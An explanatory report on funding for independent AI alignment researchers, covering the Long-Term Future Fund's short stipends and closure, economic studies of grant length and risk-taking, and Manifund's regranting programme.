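# Ways to fund independent alignment researchers beyond short individual grants

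## What is the trouble with living from one short grant to the next?

Independent alignment researchers study how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with human interests. They choose their own problems, and no university or ordinary employer pays for their work. Some do mathematics, some study the inner workings of language models, and many are newcomers still teaching themselves the field. Since the late 2010s, a few philanthropic funders have supported them with stipends, which are grants to individuals, mainly for living costs, that last a fixed number of months, often six. When a grant ends, the researcher applies again or finds something else to do.

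Much of the public information about these stipends comes from one funder, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds tied to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers. LTFF started in 2017 and was among the first to make small grants to individuals, as its departing chair, Asya Bergal, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). It closed in August 2026.

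### From application to renewal

Applicants began by filling in a form, which took less than an hour according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*. They described a project, named a sum and gave some evidence of ability. Even substantial evidence could leave the outcome in doubt. *The grant decision boundary* contains fictionalised versions of some applications that LTFF's managers had only just accepted or rejected. One is a request for $60,000 to continue six months of independent research on deception in language models. The applicant has papers in major machine learning venues and has built a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150.

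The applicant then waited for an answer. Usually one fund manager evaluated the application and a second person checked the decision. If the fund approved the application, it awarded a single sum for the whole period, and the recipient sorted out tax, insurance and a place to work. Anyone who wanted to continue applied again with an account of what the first grant had produced.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists LTFF's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, except those to 52 recipients who asked for no public report. Twenty-three entries describe a six-month stipend for one person to do AI safety research or train for it. These stipends range from $4,524 to $70,000, with a median of $28,875, or about $4,800 a month. Fund managers often aimed for roughly 70 percent of what the person would earn for similar work in industry.

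Not everyone got six months. About eighteen people on the same list received a year or more for alignment work, not counting doctoral students, though only three of those grants ran past twelve months. (Many entries state no length, so these counts are rough.)

LTFF no longer offers any of this. EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that the fund had closed, and it no longer takes applications or donations (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). Its last head, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that he and the other managers had work they thought more valuable than grantmaking. He also described friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally complex and took up a disproportionate share of the charity's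 time. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors allocate money together. Roughly another $0.9 million is going towards starting a successor.

That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is open to individuals at any time and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's head, Lowe Lundin (2026), put the starting budget at about $1 million and hoped to raise several times more. At LTFF's old median, $1 million would fund about 34 six-month stipends if it funded nothing else. Lundin wants fast decisions but declined to publish a target time until his team could meet it, and warned that the first months would be slow. He promised figures in a quarterly report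 before the end of 2026.

The new fund may also suit people seeking a first grant better than those seeking a fourth. Lundin wants it to be the place to go for anyone starting something new, and he thinks the field lacks organisations most of all. An independent researcher three years into the same theoretical problem is formally eligible, but may not be the kind of applicant he has in mind.

### Time and freedom are different things

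People who complain about short grants tend to mix up two problems. One is about time, where it helps to distinguish runway from horizon. Runway is the number of months the money in hand will last at present spending. Horizon is how far ahead a researcher can plan, given the money already committed and the chance of getting more.

LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). By the third or fourth grant, Smith presumably had some reason to expect another and could plan a little beyond the roughly six months that each one covered. But nobody had promised another grant, and the odds depended on more than Smith's work. LTFF accepted 37.4 percent of all applications in the period to April 2023 and 19.3 percent in the next eleven months. Those rates include both newcomers and people seeking renewal, so they are not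 Smith's odds. They do show how much the fund's standard could change for reasons unrelated to any one applicant, in this case a funding shortage that peaked around September 2023.

The other problem is legibility pressure, the incentive to choose work whose value a funder can see quickly over work the researcher thinks is more important. A long grant does not remove this pressure, since a doctoral student may have several years of funding and still need to publish steadily. Zhang and colleagues mentioned academia's publish-or-perish culture as a reason that other funding might not have worked for some discreet biosecurity research they funded.

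A short grant can come with almost no conditions. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered independent researchers $10,000 a month for one to twelve months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher himself, was giving out about $120,000 that year on his own judgement. An application could be a single paragraph. He thought detailed oversight and roadmaps were often unhelpful for open-ended research, so he would pay people for whatever they got done.

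Christiano's renewal scheme brings the pressure back. After the grant, a researcher could ask him what he would have been willing to pay for the finished work in hindsight, and then sell him up to half of the credit for it. In his example, Alice gets $60,000 for six months. He values her output at $300,000, so she sells 30 percent of it and receives $90,000 for the next six months. Had he valued it at $100,000, the same 30 percent would have brought her $30,000, and he supposed that she might not renew. Alice is free for the first six months, but if she needs a second grant, she has good reason to spend them on something Christiano will value afterward. He said this was likely to be work on topics he already understood, because he could evaluate it most easily.

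A short grant pressures researchers to make their work easy for funders to judge, mainly because they must soon apply again. The strength of this pressure depends on what evidence the funder accepts, and LTFF sometimes funded people on the basis of very few results it could judge. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, recommended $100,000 over two years to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for mathematical research. He had engaged relatively little with the central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on references and the quality of her contributions to other discussions. He also recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research while disagreeing "pretty strongly" with its direction.

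These two grants are good evidence that a funder can back work it does not understand or does not believe in. But the LTFF had funded both researchers before. Turner's earlier stipends, from 2020 to 2022, were $30,000, $30,000 and $31,500. Habryka could judge the researchers by their records, which a newcomer doing equally obscure work would not have had.

### One six-month grant, month by month

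Suppose a researcher receives LTFF's median stipend of $28,875 for January to June and spends it evenly. The research in this calendar is invented, but the stipend amount and waiting times come from LTFF.

| Month | Money left at month's end | Research | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $24,060 | Reads earlier work, sets up experiments | None needed yet |
| February | $19,250 | Runs first experiments, most of which fail | Shows early notes to possible referees |
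| March | $14,440 | Finds one line that looks promising | Looks up other funders' deadlines |
| April | $9,630 | Repeats the promising result and checks it | Drafts the renewal application |
| May | $4,810 | Starts a public write-up | Applies by 7 May |
| June | $0 | Finishes the write-up | Waits, and looks for other work |

The May date is based on LTFF's mean response time, which Bergal gave as 54 days. Counting back 54 days from 30 June gives 7 May. At the median of 29 days, an application sent on 1 June would be answered by 30 June, but about half of applicants waited longer. Jonas_ (2021) had announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* that the fund aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. Applications then grew from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, while the managers mostly worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week on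 top of their main jobs. Bergal blamed the delays on this part-time set-up and took a fair share of the blame herself.

By 7 May, the researcher has had a little over four months to produce something. To leave a month for finding a job if the answer is no, the researcher has to apply around 7 April, just over halfway through the grant. Researchers could also have to wait for payment after approval. When Bergal and colleagues published their report, LTFF had approved Turner's $220,000 but had not yet paid it.

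By April or May, a researcher could have a replication of someone else's result, an early finding or a blog post, but a peer-reviewed paper is unlikely. LTFF accepted modest evidence at this stage in March 2023, when it gave a team of four $167,480 for six months to extend a method for detecting whether a language model treats a statement as true. The team had begun a replication and had some ideas for extending it. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the grant, did not find the ideas amazing, but two established researchers had given strong references.

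That sort of flexibility helps a project that produces early signs of progress much more than one whose first year is spent finding out which definitions are wrong. The form takes an hour. The larger drawback, if there is one, is that a researcher choosing a problem in January may pick a different one because there must be something to show by spring. We have to look at the experiments on grant length to learn whether people do choose differently when they have longer funding.

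The calendar also works only if the funder is operating normally, and LTFF wasn't always. In 2025 EA Funds stopped processing new grants for June and July during a legal reorganisation. On 5 May, Nicole S and calebp (2025) warned in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* that applications arriving after 9 May would wait until at least 1 August. Our researcher, applying on 7 May, would have made the cut-off by two days but might not have had an answer before the pause. One who had relied on the median and waited until 1 June to apply would have spent all of July without income or a decision. After the pause LTFF put registered charities first and asked individuals to allow extra time (EA Funds, *Evaluation Process Update*), and a year later it closed.

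### Accounts from people who tried it

*I'm leaving AI alignment*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2020, describes one researcher's decision to quit after four years of trying to enter the field. Christiano had funded him for nine months, spread between January 2019 and January 2020. He had decided he needed $5,000 a month. He wrote that this sounded like a lot to a student but was not much compared with a software developer's pay, and that it had to cover his own social insurance, time off for accounts and taxes, and savings for the gaps between grants.

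By his own account, his results were not obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He then applied to LTFF and another fund, and both rejected him. He thought he had also failed to build relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the fund managers. He blamed nobody else and said people had treated him well.

His account could describe a promising researcher who ran out of time, or a funder finding out at modest cost that someone was not going to succeed. It does show that he was still judged at the end of a grant with light conditions, and that he thought references were part of what he lacked. References were also the main reason Kosoy's application succeeded.

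Other people have described different troubles in online discussions. The head of a support organisation for alignment researchers gave up after its money ran out while it waited for an LTFF decision, and asked for better communication more than for speed. Some grant recipients later told the same person that they had won funding a couple of times, disliked the experience and never reapplied. A software engineer hoping to switch careers in 2023 saw publishing his best ideas as the natural way to impress a funder, but worried that some of them might help companies build more powerful AI. A parent of two children ruled out grants of six to twelve months as too insecure.

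These people all chose to tell their stories, and someone who quits usually has more reason to do so than someone whose third renewal went through smoothly. The funders' own success stories have the opposite bias, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they highlight are probably unrepresentative. Neither kind of account captures people like the parent of two well, because those who never apply don't appear in a grant database. None of this evidence can establish how often short stipends drive good researchers away, though the accounts help show how it happens.

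### Why funders keep grants short

The strongest reason for short grants is that grantmakers often cannot tell in advance who will be good at alignment research. None of the four people on the team Larsen evaluated had an established research record, and he wanted to give them a chance and see how they did. Six months is long enough to learn something about a newcomer, and neither side loses much if the results are discouraging. Christiano went further and wrote that many people should follow a more traditional career instead of taking this kind of funding.

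Short grants also let a funder support more people on a limited budget. LTFF gave John Wentworth, an established independent researcher, $180,000 for one year in 2022; the same sum would have covered six people for six months at the median. Lundin expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. A funder who believes that will want to make many small grants.

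The last advantage of short grants is that they are easy to stop, so a fund can change direction when the field does. In 2024, LTFF raised its standard for research into the inner workings of neural networks because other funders and employers had entered the area. Researchers can change direction too, and Smith did so while producing substantial work over two years of six-month grants. The grants began in January 2022 with software tools to help alignment researchers, moved by September to a theory of how AI systems acquire values, and by 2023 had led to work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang counted such work among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. A senior researcher strongly disagreed with him about the independent contribution and thought similar work at the AI company Anthropic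 was much more valuable.

This case is convincing for a first grant but gets weaker with each renewal. By the third, the funder has already run its cheap test, yet the researcher's funding still ends in a few months. LTFF's managers seem to have accepted this for people like Turner, Wentworth and Kosoy, who got grants of a year or two. The problem remains for researchers who have done well enough to be worth keeping but aren't yet well known enough to be trusted without quick results.

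Researchers living on short grants have had other options. Manifund gives chosen individuals budgets from which to recommend grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines several evaluators' judgements in a procedure called the S-process, and Lightspeed Grants tried to make similar decisions quickly. A fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project without charity status, can let a researcher take grants they couldn't otherwise get. A small research organisation can offer a job. For the person being paid, it matters most whether an option gives more secure time than a six-month stipend and whether it reduces the pressure to produce work that outsiders can quickly recognise as good.

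## Does longer or more secure funding change what researchers attempt?

A funder who commits two years of stipend instead of six months takes on more risk, but the researcher may use the security to try something harder. Economists have tested versions of this idea on biologists, university professors and people running a simulated lemonade stand. None of these tests was on alignment researchers as a group, so how far the results apply to their stipends depends on how similar their situation is.

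### A known method and an untried one

The economist Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models a worker who has two periods to get results. In each period, the worker can use a method with a known chance of success or try a new one whose chance is uncertain. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success makes it look better than the known method, and after a failure the worker can go back to the known one.

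Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new idea has a 40 percent chance of being right, in which case it succeeds every time, and otherwise it never does. On average, ten researchers on each path would get these results:

| | Successes in period one | Successes in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten use the known method throughout | 5 | 5 | 10 |
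| Ten try the new idea first | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Of the ten who try the new idea, four discover that it is right and succeed again in the second period. The other six return to the known method, and three of them succeed. Trying the new idea therefore produces more successes over the two periods, even though it produces fewer in the first.

Suppose the funder drops everyone who fails in period one. The known method gives a researcher a 50 percent chance of a second grant, and the new idea gives 40 percent. Someone who mainly needs to keep getting paid should choose the known method. If the funder instead guarantees both periods and bases the next decision on results from period two, the chance of another grant is 50 percent with the known method and 70 percent with the new idea, so the same person should try the new idea.

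Manso gives the general condition. Let *p* be the known method's chance of success, *e* the new method's expected chance at the start, and *s* its expected chance after one success. Trying the new method is worthwhile when

*e* ≥ *p* − *p*(*s* − *p*) / (1 + *s* − *p*).

When *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, the right-hand side is one third. A new idea can therefore be worth trying even if its initial chance of success is well below the known method's 50 percent, because the researcher can use what they learn in the second period. With more periods, that initial chance could be lower still.

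In the model, the funder sees a worker's results but not the method used, and the worker can slack off. The cheapest pay scheme that gets workers to explore offers nothing for an early success alone, since that is more likely to come from the known method. It pays for a success that follows a failure and for two successes in a row. If the new method is risky enough, the scheme may even pay for an early failure. A series of short contracts can get workers to repeat a known method as cheaply as one long contract, but using short contracts to get them to explore costs more and is sometimes impossible.

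The threat of dismissal can discourage or encourage exploration. It discourages workers who are tempted by the safe method. But if a worker likes the new idea and the main danger is laziness, Manso finds that the threat lowers the cost of motivating exploration. Many independent researchers presumably chose to work independently so they could pursue their own ideas. For them, the theory supports removing the renewal deadline only if their need for the next payment outweighs their interest in the risky problem.

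### Biologists with patient funders

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the US National Institutes of Health. The reviewers gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it and had strong evidence within four years, which is eight times the length of a six-month stipend. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. By his own account, his funding would have ended if the data had come too late.

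In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether longer, more secure funding leads scientists to take on riskier work. They compared scientists on ordinary NIH grants with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit that funds biomedical research. An NIH grant typically ran for three to five years and paid for a specified project, and review panels often wanted substantial preliminary evidence. Howard Hughes appointed most investigators in the sample for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction freely. When it dropped someone, it kept paying for two more years while they looked for other money.

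In practice, the institute seemed to tolerate early failure. An investigator's recent achievements did not clearly affect the first renewal but did affect the second. About 15.5 percent lost their appointment at the first review, and 28.3 percent of those who remained lost it at the second.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields and still needed NIH money to run their laboratories. After removing people without a reasonable match, they had 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled the investigators', then compared how each group's output changed.

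In the study's preferred estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39 percent. Papers in the top 5 percent by citations rose by 55 percent, and those in the top 1 percent nearly doubled. Appointed scientists also produced 35 percent more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had published before their appointment. The keywords on their papers were newer and overlapped about 10 percent less with those on their earlier work.

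If the jury simply picked the best scientists, that could easily explain the extra successes, but it is harder to see why it would also lead to more flops. The jury may still have recognised people who were about to branch out anyway, and Azoulay and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

They also acknowledge that the investigators had generous budgets and did not publish more per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questioned whether a scheme for a narrow elite could work at a larger scale. These are fair doubts about the size of the effect, but the comparison is still decent evidence that the whole package made already successful scientists take more risks.

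The two groups' output looked much the same for the first three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five. Some investigators said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, which suggests that even a five-year appointment did not make everyone feel secure right away.

### The threat of losing the money

An experiment can separate the effect of pay rules from the effect of how much time people have. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports an experiment in which people at a Harvard laboratory ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked reasonably well in the business district. The best location was outside the school, but customers there wanted a very different lemonade that was sweet, cheap and pink. Anyone who moved there had to change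 several things before the move increased their profits.

The experimenters randomly assigned people to different pay schemes:

| Pay scheme | People | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | about 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | about 40% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | about 80% |
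| Rounds 11–20 only, but low early profits end the game | 71 | 47% | about 45% |
| As above, with a severance payment | 78 | 59% | about 65% |

People who could fail without penalty in the first ten rounds and then earn money from what they had learned did best and also made the highest average profit over the whole game. They made 111 francs of play money a round, compared with 102 for people on a fixed wage and 96 for people with ordinary profit sharing. When low early profits could end the game, the share who finished at the school fell from about 80 to 45 percent. A severance payment of 250 francs, half of what the fixed-wage group earned in ten rounds, reversed more than half of that drop.

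The benefit of severance is less certain than the table suggests, because the table's last column leaves out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included them and looked at location choices after ten rounds, the threat of termination still reduced success, but the improvement from severance was no longer statistically significant. However, severance clearly increased exploration in the first ten rounds.

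A stipend that nobody will review is a bit like the fixed wage in Ederer and Manso's experiment. People on that wage explored a fair amount but less carefully, and only 55 percent kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those paid for later profits. A stipend up for renewal in six months is more like the version of the game that could end early. Ederer and Manso set the cut-off for continuing at a level people could reach by following the old manager's advice, and they say the harm from the threat of ending early depends crucially on that choice. For a researcher who soon has to reapply, replicating someone else's result may be a similarly safe option.

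Random assignment makes cause and effect much clearer here than in the biology comparison. But a session lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, so participants weren't risking their livelihoods or careers.

### Length and amount on their own

The theory's author helped run both of those studies, so a third by other people is useful. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the size and length chosen at random. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The options were to take more risk, work faster, move in new directions, expand current projects or make their work more reliable.

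Doubling the length of a grant reduced the share of professors who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36 percent. On average, length had no clear effect on risk-taking. But for professors with tenure, which is close to a permanent job, doubling the length increased willingness to take risks by about seven points more than it did for professors without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may face evaluations on a timetable that a slightly longer grant does not change.

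Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects. They also seemed to draw professors away from new directions, but this result became uncertain once the researchers corrected for making ten comparisons. The researchers estimate that realistic changes in grant design, of 15 to 30 percent, would shift any one of these choices by only one or two points.

The survey also asked professors how large a longer grant would have to be to seem as good as a short one of a stated size. Professors would give up about $57,000, or 7 percent of the average grant, to extend it from three and a half years to four and a half. They valued a percentage increase in money more than three times as much as the same percentage increase in time.

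That exchange rate is a poor guide to what someone on a stipend wants. In the survey, the whole grant arrived at once and its length only set a deadline for spending it. The professors earned an average of about $157,000 a year, of which only $25,000 came from grants. For someone living on the grant, stretching six months' money over a year means a 50 percent pay cut. Myers and Tham also predicted that people with less access to other funding would care more about grant length, and their data supported this. Independent researchers often have little other funding, so they may value longer grants considerably more than the professors did.

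Only 3.3 percent of the people contacted completed the survey. Their publications and grants were similar to those of other professors, which makes the low response rate less of a concern. But they were choosing between hypothetical grants, and could say they would take more risks without having to take them.

### Better researchers or bolder ones?

If a fund switches to longer grants and then sees more ambitious work, the same people may be choosing differently, or the fund may be attracting different people. Myers and Tham think the change in who applies probably matters more. They point to a 2015 NIH scheme whose grants ran about 30 percent longer with 10 to 20 percent less money. Their estimates imply that giving a professor this grant instead of a standard one would change each strategy choice by about one point. But some scientists welcomed the trade while others feared having to lay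 people off, so the scheme would probably attract a different mix of laboratories.

Self-selection is less of a concern in the Howard Hughes comparison because scientists could not apply and each university could nominate only a few. The jury's selection is still a problem. In the lemonade experiment, neither kind of selection could explain the differences between the starting groups, and the effect was still large. The cleanest evidence is therefore for tolerating early failure, though it comes from the least realistic setting. The evidence that longer funding matters by itself is weaker.

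The effect of feedback is still mostly theoretical. Manso argues that researchers need feedback to know when to abandon an idea, and Howard Hughes investigators got a lot of it through annual meetings and detailed reviews. But the lemonade sellers all received the same kind of customer comments, and the professors' survey did not vary feedback, so neither study can isolate its effect. A lack of feedback could be a serious problem for independent researchers without colleagues nearby, since a longer grant might just give them more time to pursue a mistake.

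Longer grants can be useful to a funder by changing who applies, even if nobody already on a stipend changes what they work on. For example, a parent of two who ruled out short grants might apply for two years of support and turn out to be a good researcher.

### Applying this to people without a job

Scientists eligible for Howard Hughes appointments had tenure or were on the path to it, and 59 percent of the surveyed professors had tenure. Many stipend holders are newcomers with no employer. The survey result on tenure weakens the hope that a somewhat longer stipend will make them bold. A newcomer with two years of funding still has to look for a job or another grant near the end, and may want a recognisable result to show by then. A salaried post might come closer to the security of tenure.

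There is also an argument for a bigger effect. An untenured professor usually has a salary for several years, so extending a research grant adds little to their security. A researcher whose rent money runs out in June gains much more from another year. Either argument could be right, and these studies do not show which matters more.

The grants in this research were also far longer than alignment stipends. The shortest hypothetical grant in the professors' survey lasted two years, about as long as the longest stipends that the Long-Term Future Fund gave to alignment researchers. The NIH grants used as the shorter-term comparison in the biology study lasted three to five years. Extending a stipend from six months to two years would quadruple its length from a much lower starting point, so the small effects among professors do not rule out a large effect for alignment researchers.

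A funder who wanted to copy the Howard Hughes institute would sensibly start with researchers who have established records, such as Alexander Turner and Vanessa Kosoy, because they are most like the researchers in the institute's sample. For newcomers, the funder could keep the first grant short but reduce the financial risk of failure by promising a few months of pay if it refuses them further funding. At the Long-Term Future Fund's median rate, three months would cost about $14,400 for each person turned down. The severance result modestly supports trying this.

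Funders could also test the effect of longer stipends by extending a random half of those they approve. Giving ten people an extra year at the same median rate would cost about $578,000, more than half the Transformative AI Fund's starting budget. Ten people would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### When the field changes first

One objection to long funding commitments is that AI changes too quickly for them. A project may concern a kind of system that few people use a year later, and a funder who has already promised the money cannot easily move it to something more useful.

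In the earlier example, suppose the field might move on after period one, so that even researchers who found that the new idea was right would have to return to the known method. This objection has force if the idea has less than a 50 percent chance of staying useful into period two, because researchers would then do better to use the known method from the start. The break-even point is the same if the change would make both methods useless. Rapid change can therefore weaken the case for exploration itself, as well as for long grants.

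A funder can commit to a person without committing to a plan. Howard Hughes investigators could drop a failing project and spend the money on something else without asking. A researcher with secure general funding can likewise drop a problem as soon as it stops mattering, while one whose renewal depends on a result promised by June may finish the work anyway. Logan Smith's changes of topic show that short grants do not always have this effect.

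This reply works if the researcher notices that the field has changed and can adapt. It is less convincing when the funder wants a different kind of researcher, since a mathematician cannot become a good experimentalist in a few weeks. It also does not help much if the funder thinks that only work finished in the next two or three years will matter, because the Howard Hughes investigators had not pulled ahead that early.

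## Do Manifund's regrantors fund work that committees would miss?

Manifund, an American charity with an online funding platform, gives AI safety experts individual budgets and lets each decide alone whom to fund. The Howard Hughes institute, by contrast, used a jury to pick its investigators. Austin Chen founded Manifund in 2023, and in its launch post the charity promised about $2 million in six months.

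Manifund's regranting model came from the FTX Future Fund, a large donor that shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. According to Manifund, the fund had reviewed its own regranting and considered it very promising for finding new people and projects.

### From a donor's account to a researcher's

Donors can let Manifund divide their money among its regrantors, who each control a budget, or choose whose budget to increase. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5 percent towards its own costs. For 2025, it gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

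A researcher posts a public proposal on Manifund's website. Sometimes a regrantor invites the application. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. A regrantor who likes a proposal commits money and usually publishes a comment explaining why. Nobody else has to agree, though other regrantors can add money.

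Manifund then checks that the grant is eligible. Charities and individuals qualify, for-profit companies sometimes do, and political campaigns do not. Manifund can veto any grant but says it defers strongly to the regrantor. It lets regrantors fund their own projects, with more scrutiny. Manifund sends the money once the recipient has signed an agreement.

At its fastest, Manifund pays a grant less than a week after a regrantor recommends it. LTFF took 54 days on average just to answer an application. This comparison slightly favors Manifund because it leaves out the time before a regrantor decides to fund a project. A researcher who posts a proposal without knowing any regrantors could wait much longer for one to take an interest.

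### Where $5.1 million went

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public table of every grant. The grants totaled $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400 each.

The typical grant is much smaller than that average. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, included 146 grants with a mean of about $13,600 and a median of about $6,500. The table below groups them by size. Its top band starts at $28,875, LTFF's median for a six-month stipend.

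| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 54 | $93,000 | 5% |
| $5,000 to $9,999 | 28 | $164,000 | 8% |
| $10,000 to $28,874 | 46 | $608,000 | 31% |
| $28,875 or more | 18 | $1,118,000 | 56% |

(Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand, so the totals are approximate.)

Most of the money in the top band went to organisations. Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors over the cycle. Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, received $150,000; Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, $135,000; and the training organisation Apart, $115,000. Together, these four received almost 40 percent of all the funding. A feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI received $100,000.

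Judging by their titles, about a third of the grants (roughly 50 of 146) went to individuals or informal research projects. These grants made up only a fifth to a quarter of the money. About half of them were for $3,000 or less, and several paid for a trip to a conference.

Only four of the eighteen largest grants look like support for one person's research or career:

- $41,000 for evaluating how AI models choose and carry out cyberattacks
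- $40,000 for "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models"
- $38,000 for "General Career Support"
- $32,000 for a career change into AI safety

The last of these covered three months, which leaves perhaps three grants in fifteen months that could have paid someone's living costs for half a year. Titles can be misleading, and the $41,000 may have partly paid for computing or been split between several people. Some researchers also got money from more than one regrantor. For example, a project on removing dangerous knowledge from language models received about $29,000 from three of them. Even so, the total is probably no more than a handful.

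Some researchers could live on less than LTFF's median, but lowering the threshold to $25,000 adds only two grants, both to organisations.

Joel Becker, then at the AI evaluation group METR, made three of the four grants on that list. So anyone who wanted half a year of pay from Manifund in this period depended heavily on whether Becker, or one or two others, liked their work. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, made 38 grants to Becker's eleven, but none of Kidd's was above $20,000.

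### What individual researchers got

Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when Chen and another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave him $25,000 in July 2023. The grant paid for another six months at a rate about 13 percent below LTFF's median. Bloom used the time to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and to work with DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

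Rob Long's grant was much smaller. In October 2023, he was a leading researcher on whether AI systems could be conscious, and he had ideas for experiments that needed a desk and access to models at an AI company. Manifund quotes Becker as finding it preposterous that Long was unsure whether even to ask. Becker gave him $7,200 so he could spend five weeks working on the subject instead of applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

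This is the best case for regranting. Long had not yet submitted an application, so committees had nothing to consider. Becker knew Long's field and situation, and the grant was so small that many foundations would have spent a noticeable fraction of that sum deciding whether to award it.

Bloom's case is less clear. He received useful money early, but nothing in Manifund's account suggests that a committee had turned him down, and LTFF was funding similar people at the time. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, is also a less clear case. Its first funding was $2,500 from Manifund, but committees didn't miss it, since LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both supported it later.

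The $40,000 grant for "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" is closer to what an independent theorist would want. At LTFF's median rate it would last about eight months, although the grant table lists no duration. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, made the grant alone in November 2025. He had previously evaluated grants at LTFF, so he might have been able to fund the same project there.

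Regrantors also gave a lot of money to well-known organisations. Manifund itself advises that an organisation that has raised more than $1 million is probably already known to larger funders. It is less excited about a 2023 grant to Apollo Research than about its other successes, because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere. When Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's head, gave Lightcone $25,000 in December 2025, he said it was about half of his remaining budget. He had meant to spend the budget on other things, such as "individuals working on scheming research".

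Regrantors can have good reasons to fund organisations that committees already know. Two regrantors wrote that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders, and a committee can still refuse an organisation it knows well to protect its own reputation. Filling this funding gap, however, doesn't help a researcher working alone.

### Persuading one person instead of several

Manifund argues that letting regrantors decide alone encourages more speculative grants and avoids the problems of review by committee. A researcher with an odd idea needs only one regrantor who understands it, instead of having to persuade a committee.

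Regranting differs less from LTFF than it sounds, because an LTFF application usually needed only two people's approval, even for mathematics as obscure as Vanessa Kosoy's. Regranting mainly adds the chance that the person deciding already knows the work. By contrast, Zvi (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that when he evaluated applications for SFF, he put in more than the required hours but still couldn't investigate all the promising ones seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb.

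Regrantors don't have much time either. Manifund hopes they will spend at least five hours a month on regranting. That is enough to decide whether to support a former student, but not to learn a stranger's research programme. So the benefit depends on already being in a regrantor's network. The man who quit alignment in 2020, partly because he lacked people to vouch for him, would probably have had the same trouble with regrantors.

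The other complication is that Manifund publishes the project, the recipient's identity, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. It suggests three other funders for anyone who needs confidentiality, but one of them, LTFF, has closed. A researcher whose ideas seem too risky to publish has to describe the work vaguely or seek funding elsewhere.

A regrantor's public support can also attract other funders. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was the first to fund the research group Timaeus, and two more regrantors added money because of his endorsement. Manifund also reports that Nanda put $8,000 into a review of the year's AI safety research. Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, paid for the rest.

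The proposal only has to convince one regrantor, but both it and the regrantor's comment also advertise the work to every later funder. A researcher who expects to need those funders has a reason to write for them from the start, and maybe to pick a project they will like.

Manifund wants to give larger budgets to regrantors who have made good grants. Even in the programme's first month, in 2023, it raised two regrantors' budgets by $50,000 each, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. A regrantor who wants a larger budget does better with grants that look good within a year, which counts against slow theoretical work.

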